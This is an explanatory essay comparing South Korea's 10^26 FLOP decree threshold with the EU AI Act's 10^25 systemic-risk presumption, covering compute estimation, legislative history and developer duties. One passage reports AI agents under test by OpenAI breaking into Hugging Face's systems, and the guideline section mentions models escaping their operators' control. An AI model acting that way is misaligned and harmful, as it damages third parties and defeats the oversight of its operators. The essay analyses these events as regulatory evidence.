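# Compute thresholds for developers of general-purpose AI: South Korea's decree and the EU's systemic-risk test

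## Training compute, and who develops and deploys a model

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places duties on the developer of an AI model, or presumes that those duties apply. It counts the computation used in training, when computers run a model over large quantities of data and adjust its parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output. Training a larger model or using more data takes more computation, and has tended to produce a more capable model. South Korea and the European Union both rely on that tendency to identify the models whose developers must assess risks, respond to serious incidents and take other safety measures. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most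 advanced models.

### From the developer to the deployer

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, so several organisations may be involved between its training and the people its output affects. Suppose an AI company trains a language model and sells access to it. A software firm buys access and builds the model into a program that ranks job applications. A bank licenses the program and uses the rankings to decide whom to interview. The AI company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The software firm comes between them because it built a product with the model but did not train it.

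The EU's AI Act has a term for each of them, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The AI company is the model's "provider" because it develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, free or for money. The software firm is a "downstream provider" because it supplies an AI system, the working product built around a trained model. The bank is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. When the software firm builds on the AI company's model, the AI company keeps the duties for general-purpose models, and the software firm is responsible for the system.

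Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a company commissions a model from a contractor and markets it, the company is the provider, not the contractor. A developer that uploads its model to somebody else's online repository remains the provider. A developer that puts its model into its own chatbot without selling the model separately is also the provider, and has the duties for both models and systems.

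The software firm might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its parameters. The firm would then be a downstream modifier. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, divides the chain differently. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes two kinds of regulated business. An "AI developer" develops and provides AI, while an "AI-using business operator" offers users products or services that use AI obtained, directly or indirectly, from a developer. The AI company and the software firm fit these descriptions, but the bank is harder to place. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim notes that the Act doesn't cover "users", who merely receive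 AI products or services, and a bank that runs the program only on its own job applicants seems to be a user. If the bank used the model to answer its customers' questions, it would probably count as an AI-using business operator, because it would be providing a service that uses AI.

The AI-using business operator is the Korean category closest to the EU's deployer, but the two differ. Cooley, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), warns that a provider or a deployer in the EU sense could fall into either Korean category. The mismatch matters less for Korea's compute-based safety duty, because that duty falls on the developer who trained the AI unless a company further down the chain substantially modifies it.

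### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications of numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

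Eichen's legal commentary gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 "floating point operations per second", but the threshold is a cumulative total. A chip of the later H100 generation has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so reaching 10^26 FLOP/s would take about 100 billion of them. A threshold in operations per second would also measure the hardware rather than the model, since the same machine can train a small model in an hour or a very large one over months. The plural "FLOPs" is easily confused with "FLOPS", which engineers also use for the speed, and Heim and Koessler recommend "FLOP" for the quantity.

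Which operations belong in the total is more debatable. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run over a very large body of data. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and other methods, together called post-training. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The total excludes compute for safety testing and for failed experiments that taught the developer's staff something but did not change the model. Inference compute, which is used to run a finished model for its users, is not training compute either.

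Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that companies repeat it so often that re-measuring every version would be a burden with little benefit. Newer evidence weakens that argument. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. The study recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

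### Two ways to estimate the total

Nobody counts the operations one by one. Developers calculate the total either from the model or from the hardware. For the most common kind of language model, the calculation from the model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which developers divide text for training. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

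6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number used, not the total.

A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on more data. The European Commission calculates the training compute of several small models, which it does not name. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has less than a sixth as many parameters, 600 million, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

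The calculation from the hardware needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each, U the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and L the duration in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

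10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The utilisation figure is uncertain. At 30%, the same cluster would perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other, provided that in the provider's best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. Even with an error of that size, neither example above comes near the EU's threshold, but a model with a reported 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be above or below it. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both calculations, since a large gap could expose a mistake or a false declaration.

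The example cluster, which performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, also helps show how far apart the legal figures are. The rental costs below follow Heim and Koessler, who estimated about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. The cost for 10^23 is scaled down from their figure. They assumed a low rental rate for chips and excluded the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

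| Training compute | Time on the example cluster | Chip rental | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 7 hours | $70,000 | EU: indication that a model is general-purpose |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | $7 million | EU: presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | $70 million | South Korea: compute condition for the safety duty |

The lowest figure is typical of the compute used to train a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission allows exceptions, so a model that meets both conditions may not be general-purpose, and one that doesn't may still be. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to the end of 2023, according to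 Heim and Koessler. At that pace, the tenfold increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes about 20 months, though the added cost looks large.

### Scaling laws and the choice of compute

Scaling laws are patterns that researchers have found by comparing training runs of different sizes. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its "loss" measures how bad the predictions are. Loss falls as training compute rises, regularly enough for developers to extrapolate from small runs to large ones. In its simplest form, the relationship is a power law, L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b), whether from 10^22 to 10^23 or from 10^25 to 10^26. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models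 by the research group Epoch AI, which shows that larger runs also reach a lower loss across models from different developers.

Legislators are concerned with risk rather than loss. Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through three correlations: more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The second correlation is weaker than the first. Compute roughly indicates a model's average performance across many tasks but is a poor guide to its performance on any particular one, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. The third correlation also depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

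Legislators chose training compute, a crude proxy for risk, largely because better measures are either available too late or not yet reliable enough. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard direct estimates of risk as the ideal basis for a threshold in theory but far too unreliable in practice. Capability tests are a better guide than compute, but they require a finished model. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts by putting the planned number of chips or tokens into the formulas above, and it has good reason to do so with millions of dollars at stake. Erben and colleagues think that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will cross the threshold. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model.

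Training compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular test with little loss of real ability, but using less compute with the same methods and data produces a weaker model. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without having to see the model. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand those records. Because compute is expensive, most universities and small firms fall below a high threshold.

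Each of these advantages weakens over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary technical progress and not evasion. That is true, but it is of limited help to a regulator, because a model that falls below the threshold through ordinary progress can be just as dangerous. Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven years, and the threshold would begin to cover much smaller companies.

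For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. The results of that examination would then determine most of the safety measures. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which identifies very large online platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users. A high user count does not show that a platform is harmful, but regulators can check it and use it to decide which platforms to examine first.

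## Why the EU placed duties on developers as well as deployers

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act contained no compute threshold and no duties aimed at developers of general-purpose models. Negotiators added both between 2021 and 2023. They discussed compute only late in that period, after disagreeing for most of it about whether the law should regulate models or only how people use them.

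### From the 2021 proposal to the 2023 agreement

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict obligations for a system that screens job applicants but not for a spam filter. A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single use, and thousands of products may depend on it. Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that critics spotted this gap early. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, raised it in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

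An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit and take turns as chair for six months each. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the law. Under its draft Article 52a, selling or using such a system would not by itself trigger any duty. A company that gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with one, would become the provider and take on the duties. For the bank's hiring program, the duties would have fallen on the software firm, not the AI company.

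Slovenia's legal reason for proposing to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), was that a general-purpose system has no "intended purpose" in the Act's sense. Its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), adds the practical reason that the original developer may have little or no influence over whether the finished product complies. But several governments told Slovenia that the boundaries between companies in the supply chain were often unclear and that it might make sense to reconsider who should carry which duties.

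France took over the chair in January 2022. Its May draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Slovenia's article and put duties on the developer of any general-purpose system that others might use for a high-risk purpose. The developer would have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and ensure that the system was accurate and secure. It would also have to give downstream companies the information they needed to comply. These duties would apply even if a customer fine-tuned the model.

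France exempted small and medium-sized companies, and it let a developer avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The developer had to do so in good faith, and could not rely on the exclusion if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. But such an exclusion is easy to write, and a regulator would have struggled to prove what a developer expected.

In December 2022 the governments agreed on a common position that kept the French principle. Certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would first have to work out how, after a consultation and an impact assessment, as the Council of the EU announced in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT at about the same time. In Uuk's view, the chatbot made an already known gap in the Act "politically impossible to ignore".

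Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The governments' position had dealt with AI systems, but Parliament's Article 28b dealt with the "foundation models" inside them. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that foundation models did not count as high-risk by default, so their developers avoided the heaviest rules.

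Under the proposed text, developers had to meet the new duties before releasing a model, whether they offered it alone or inside a product. The law firm Fieldfisher called these duties "extremely far-reaching and complex" in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. It thought OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the text had already been law.

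### The objection of November 2023

Weeks before the final talks, the three largest EU economies, Germany, France and Italy, objected to binding rules for foundation models. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they jointly argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and a "two-tier approach" with stricter rules for some of them.

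Their alternative was "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card, which might give the number of parameters, the intended uses and limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A new governance body could check the cards. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches.

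France itself had drafted binding duties for developers only eighteen months earlier. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, suspects that national companies were part of the reason for the change. The German government enthusiastically supported the AI company Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former digital minister under President Macron, was leading lobbying for the French company Mistral, which he had co-founded. Meyer's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The governments wrote only that they wanted "European players" to emerge.

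Members of Parliament walked out of a meeting with the governments' representatives over the issue, according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). Axel Voss, a German member, said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which was what Parliament was asking for. He had a point, since the three governments already accepted that developers should document their models and test their security. They differed from Parliament mainly on how much the law should prescribe and whether a regulator could punish a developer that did not comply.

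Spain, which then held the Council presidency, sent the other governments a compromise on 28 November 2023. It observed in its covering note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), that the Council and Parliament shared the same concerns but had focused on different parts of the AI value chain. The compromise gave every developer of a general-purpose model some duties and added more for models with systemic risk. It used two figures to identify models with systemic risk: 10^26 operations of training compute, which the US government had adopted as a threshold a month earlier, and 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

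Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a draft of 6 December 2023, lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, so more models would reach the stricter tier on compute. It also dropped the number of business users as an automatic trigger. The November text had required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the December draft required this only of developers whose models carried systemic risk.

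The final talks began that afternoon, and the negotiators settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the pressure for codes of conduct. That is broadly right, since the Act has binding duties, fines and the two tiers that France, Germany and Italy had opposed. But the three governments got some of what they wanted. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, and most of the duties below the stricter tier concern documentation.

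### Arguments for developer duties

The most direct argument is that only the developer can see the training data and change the model. The software firm that sells the hiring program usually receives only the model's answers. Suppose the model ranks women lower because of a pattern in its training data. The firm could discover the lower rankings by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and could then change its instructions to the model or correct the rankings. But only the developer could find the cause in the data or retrain the model.

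This holds less well for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The software firm could retrain such a model itself, though it would rarely know what was in the original data. The AI company, in turn, does not see the bank's vacancies or the people who apply for them. The argument therefore supports a duty to share information more strongly than a duty to answer for every product. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations. A large bank might obtain the same documents by contract, but a small software firm has little bargaining power.

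A flaw in a model can also spread to every product that contains it. If a thousand firms build on the same model, the developer can fix the flaw more cheaply than the firms can each find it and work around it, and some of them never will. A legal commentary on Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that manufacturers can fit to civilian or military machines. By the same comparison, checks on the developer are not enough, because a sound engine does not make a badly built aircraft safe. A flaw may also matter in one product and not in another. For example, a model that invents court cases is a danger to a lawyer's clients but little danger to people playing a video game.

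This second argument is about the number of users more than compute. A modest model built into 50,000 products can spread a flaw further than a much larger one with a handful of customers. The threshold of 10,000 business users in the November draft would have covered some such models. Heim and Koessler also see a case for combining compute with the number of users, but a developer doesn't know that number before release. The compute presumption rests mainly on the idea that more capable models are more dangerous, and the spread of flaws supports it only indirectly.

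Rules on use also cannot prevent harms that arise before deployment or without it. For example, a thief can steal a model's parameters from the developer's computers before the developer has sold anything. The negotiators changed their position on this stage in the last days of the talks. The draft of 28 November excluded research, development and prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. It required developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from putting the model on the market and from its use. The draft of 6 December dropped the exclusion and required these developers to address risks from the model's "development" as well.

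*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. OpenAI was testing the agents and they were not part of a customer's product, so duties on its customers could not have prevented the break-in. The incident is strong evidence that a model can do damage outside the developer's own systems before anyone puts it to its intended use. It is much weaker evidence that the EU's duties on developers prevent such damage, because OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice and the duties had applied for almost a year. However, the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026. The final Act also brought back an exclusion for models used in research, development or prototyping before release,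 so a developer might argue that its duties do not cover a model it has only tested.

The last argument is that a regulator can watch a few developers more easily than many thousands of deployers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. She wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A Commission official put the office's whole staff at 145, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. An office of that size could not inspect every employer that uses a hiring tool. The Act leaves most supervision of AI systems to national authorities.

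Touzet's argument is about where to send inspectors. It does not show that developers cause most of the harm, or that a well-supervised developer will have careful customers. It also depends on the number of developers staying small, which cheaper computation makes less likely. Supervising a few very large companies can also bring pressure from foreign governments, which a regulator inspecting a mid-sized employer does not have to expect. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

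### The case for regulating use

People who want to regulate only the uses of AI point out that harm depends on context. Sorting texts by quality is harmless when a program recommends novels, but it can deprive people of their livelihoods when a program ranks job applicants. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe wanted to compete at the top, Euronews reported. He was right that the danger of unfair hiring and similar harms lies in the application, and the Act regulates them by use.

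This argument is weaker when a capability is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The draft of 6 December mentions models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, find and exploit weaknesses in software, or copy themselves. An employer can follow rules on hiring tools, but a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is already breaking the law and will not carry out a risk assessment first. The developer can test for the capability beforehand and refuse such requests or restrict access.

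Developers also cannot foresee every use, and Slovenia's reasoning was sensible on this point. The French draft of 2022 disregarded this limit. It required developers to read every reference to a system's "intended purpose" as meaning its possible high-risk uses. An AI company would have had to either manage its model's risks in hiring, credit scoring, education and other regulated fields all at once, or forbid all of those uses in its instructions.

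A developer can carry out many duties without knowing who will use its model. It can document the training, disclose known weaknesses, protect the parameters from theft and test whether the model can break into computers. The final Act relies heavily on such duties. Not knowing the users is still a problem in the stricter tier, where the developer must also assess large-scale risks from the model's use and so has to guess how people will use it.

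The third concern is the burden on research and open release. Before the governments adopted their position in December 2022, the business federation BusinessEurope wrote that it was "gravely troubled" that the Act would limit the use of AI in Europe. Universities and small companies can rarely afford compliance departments, and a group that gives its model away has no sales to pay for one. The EU responded with exemptions, and Uuk explains that a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, unless the model carries systemic risk.

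Parliament had at first wanted to bind only the major developers, most of them American, according to Euronews. France, Germany and Italy thought customers might then trust smaller European companies less, so they wanted their code to bind all developers. Their worry is reasonable for a company that sells to banks or hospitals, but it matters less for a university group that publishes a model for other researchers.

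The exemptions do not help the developers of the largest open models. The commentary on Mondaq lists measures that developers can take against systemic risk, including staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse and limits on publishing the parameters. A developer that has published the parameters cannot monitor the people who downloaded them or take the model back. It must therefore reduce the risk before release, and may have to abandon open release if it can't. The commentary predicts that AI development will become less open as a result and describes this loss of openness as possibly necessary. Whether the loss is justified depends on how dangerous a particular model is.

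### A hiring tool under both layers

The EU kept its rules on uses and added rules on models because neither set covers the whole chain from developer to deployer. In the bank's hiring program, for example, the AI company's model might be less accurate with applications written in Estonian.

The AI company has to document its model and tell the software firm about its limitations, including this one if it knows of it. If the model carries systemic risk, the company must also test it for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, most of which will be unrelated to hiring. The software firm's system screens job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules take effect, the firm will have to manage the risks in hiring and make sure the system is accurate enough for that purpose. It can use the AI company's documentation for this, but it will also need to run its own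 tests with realistic job applications. The bank will have to follow the software firm's instructions and assign competent people to check the rankings.

If the Act regulated only the use of AI, the software firm would have to sell an accurate program, but the Act would not require the AI company to tell it about the weakness in Estonian. The firm might learn of the weakness only when rejected applicants complained. The Act also would not require anyone to find out whether the same model could help an intruder break into the bank's network, because neither the software firm nor the bank intends to use it that way.

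If only developers had duties, the AI company could test its model thoroughly and describe it honestly, and the bank could still reject every applicant ranked below fiftieth without reading their applications. The AI company would not see this happen and could do little about it if it did.

Having two layers of duties also duplicates some work and lets each company blame another. If the program ranks older applicants unfairly, the cause may be the model, the software firm's instructions to it or the way the bank describes its vacancies, and each company may have tested only its own part. If the software firm modifies the model enough to count as a provider itself, it has the developer's duties as well as those for its hiring program.

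## South Korea: a compute threshold set by presidential decree

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the Framework Act, covers the safety of very large AI systems. It uses training compute to determine which systems are covered, but the National Assembly left the threshold to the government, which set it by decree at 10^26 operations and added two further conditions. When the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no AI model in the world met all three conditions.

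### Article 32 and the rules beneath it

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, after a committee merged nineteen bills into one. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, quotes the chairman of another committee, who said the bill should pass first and lawmakers could resolve any unfinished parts by amendment. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the presidential council on AI strategy, and he has argued for years that the Act needs changing. He places Article 32 in line with the declarations that governments adopted at the AI summits in Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Article 32 also draws partly on SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The figure of 10^26 matches the one the US government adopted in 2023.

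Under Article 32, an "AI business operator" must ensure the safety of any AI system trained with at least the amount of compute set by presidential decree. It must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a risk management system that monitors and responds to accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister publishes a notice on how operators should meet these requirements.

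The article applies to AI systems in general, not only general-purpose models. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines an AI system broadly as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some degree of autonomy. A system that could only drive cars would therefore be covered if it met the conditions.

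A presidential decree is a set of binding rules that fills in a statute. Article 75 of the South Korean constitution lets the President issue decrees on matters that a statute delegates within a specific scope and on matters necessary to enforce the statute. The National Assembly doesn't vote on them. The responsible ministry publishes a draft for comment. The draft then goes through regulatory and legal review, followed by a meeting of vice-ministers and then the Cabinet, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note on a later amendment. The President signed the Enforcement Decree, No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. It took effect the next day, together with the Act.

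| Rule | Who can change it | What it settles about the safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 32 | National Assembly | The duties, and compute as the test for them |
| Enforcement Decree, Article 24(1) | President and Cabinet, usually on the ministry's draft | 10^26 operations and two further conditions |
| Ministerial notice | Minister of Science and ICT | How to carry out the duties and submit the results |
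| AI Safety Assurance Guideline | The ministry | Detailed explanation, not binding on the courts |

The government can change the threshold fairly quickly. It published a draft amendment to the decree on 21 May 2026, took comments until 19 June and approved the final text on 14 July, and the amendment was in force on 21 July. On the same timetable, it could change the threshold in two months. This speed is useful because computation keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving. Because the threshold is set by decree, companies and foreign governments that want to change it need to persuade only the government, not a parliamentary majority. Park writes that the South Korean government has carefully considered the views of the large American technology companies, partly because of the alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes.

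The July amendment, No. 36506, did not change the threshold. Shin & Kim list five subjects in the draft: groups that have difficulty using AI, public procurement, help with the cost of AI products, venture capital for start-ups, and research institutes. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes the approved text similarly. Four months later, the ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) still gave the threshold as 10^26 and listed the same two further conditions.

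### The three conditions

A system falls under the safety duty only if it meets all three conditions in Article 24(1) of the decree:

- Its training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its level of risk could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

A very advanced system trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore exempt, no matter how dangerous it is. A system trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP is also exempt if its technology is out of date.

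The compute figure stayed the same from the first draft to the final decree, but the rest of the test changed. Chambers (2025) describes the draft that the ministry released on 8 September 2025, after more than 70 rounds of consultation. Article 23(1) of that draft required a system to reach 10^26 operations and also to meet criteria that the minister would publish in a notice, taking into account the state of AI technology and the degree of risk. The minister could have changed those criteria without going to the Cabinet.

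A formal draft followed on 12 November and was open for comment until 22 December. The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* described the draft mainly as clarifying the rules on high-impact AI (AI used in sensitive fields such as hiring and medicine), transparency and impact assessments. The decree that the President signed in January includes the conditions on technology and risk in the text itself.

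This makes the conditions harder to change but no clearer. The decree has no measure for "state-of-the-art", such as a ranking on capability tests or a maximum age. The September version would have relied on published criteria, which might have been more specific. The risk condition is also somewhat circular, because a developer has to assess its system's risks to find out whether the law requires it to assess them.

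It is doubtful whether the decree may add these conditions. Article 32 mentions only compute and leaves the government to prescribe the "standard" that the compute must reach. On a literal reading, the National Assembly decided that a large amount of training compute was enough and left the government to decide only how much. Other parts of the Act support this reading because they let the decree add categories or exceptions, and Article 32 has no comparable clause. Article 31, on labelling AI output, expressly leaves exceptions for realistic synthetic media to the decree, and the definition of high-impact AI allows the decree to add fields of use.

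The government could reply that a "standard" may have several parts, and that the conditions limit the duty to the systems the Assembly was worried about. The first argument is strained, because an amount of computation must equal or exceed the standard, and neither a system's novelty nor its danger is an amount of computation. The second is stronger as a policy argument than as a reading of the text.

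South Korean courts may not settle the question soon. They can review whether a decree is lawful when a case depends on it, but developers have little reason to challenge this one because the extra conditions only help them. Someone harmed by an exempt system would have a reason, but would first need a lawsuit in which the safety duty mattered. Park complains that the ministry's rules altered the logic of other parts of the Act, but he considers the changes to the safety duty narrow because it applies to so few developers. His view seems too generous if the added conditions reduce the number of developers covered from a few to none.

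There are sensible reasons for the conditions. As chips become cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will cover smaller companies, and the state-of-the-art condition would keep the duty on the leading developers. But a model doesn't become safer when a better one appears. If it can help somebody attack a power grid, it can still do so after its developer releases a successor, and the power company may not have improved its defences by then.

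### What a covered developer must do

On 22 January 2026, the ministry published its AI Safety Assurance Guideline with the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Eichen describes what the new rules and guidance require under the statute's two headings, risk management and incident response.

To manage risk, the developer first looks for possible errors, bias, security weaknesses and ways to misuse the system. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers try to make the system do harm. It then judges how severe and how likely each risk is, how often it might arise and how well the developer could control it. The people who do this work must come from several disciplines and be independent of the teams that develop and sell the system. The developer must document the assessments and update them every quarter.

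Next, the developer ranks the risks and chooses measures against them. More serious risks need approval at a higher level in the company. After taking these measures, the developer repeats the assessment to see whether they worked. For example, if red-teamers got a model to write working malicious software, the company might train it to refuse such requests, and would then have to test the new version to see whether the training had succeeded.

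The developer must decide in advance what counts as a safety incident and watch for early signs of one. Eichen's examples include illegal output, exposure of personal information, a major malfunction and loss of control over the system. A dedicated team handles incidents under written procedures, and everyone who works on the system needs training in those procedures.

The reporting deadlines are short. If a developer discovers at noon on 1 March that its model has been disclosing users' medical records, it must notify the ministry by noon on 2 March. If the other periods also run from the discovery, it must deliver an initial report on its response by 8 March and a report on the resolution by 16 March. That may be enough time to stop a leak, but it may not be enough to find out why a model escaped its operators' control. In that case, the developer might have to file the resolution report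 while much of the problem remains unresolved.

Apart from incident reports, the developer must send documentation of its safety measures to the ministry within three months of determining that a system meets the conditions. It must send more within one month if it discovers new risks or modifies the system in a way that increases risk.

The statute contains none of these deadlines. Article 32 requires the operator to submit results to the minister but sets no deadline for doing so, and it leaves the method to the minister's notice. Eichen regards the guidance as interpretive and likely to change. A developer that reported an incident after 30 hours would clearly have departed from the guidance. Whether it had also broken the law would depend on whether the deadline comes from the notice, which has a basis in the statute, or only from the guideline.

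The developer also makes the first judgement about whether the duty applies. Article 33 lets a company ask the minister to confirm whether its system counts as high-impact AI, but Article 32 has no such procedure. Companies can consult a ministry support desk about the scope of the law. A company that concludes on its own that its system is not state-of-the-art has nothing to submit, and the ministry may never learn how it reached that conclusion.

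### From "AI business operators" to developers

Article 32 places the safety duty on "AI business operators", a term that covers both AI developers and AI-using business operators. Read literally, this might mean that both the AI company that trained a large model and a software firm that builds it into a hiring program have to manage the model's risks.

The ministry narrowed this through its rules and guidelines. The safety duty applies to development business operators, according to both Park's comparison of the statute with the ministry's rules and Eichen's account.

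This division is sensible because companies that build on a model would mostly repeat the developer's tests with less information. But it depends largely on the ministry's interpretation, which a future ministry could change, and a court could decide that the statute applies to both kinds of operator.

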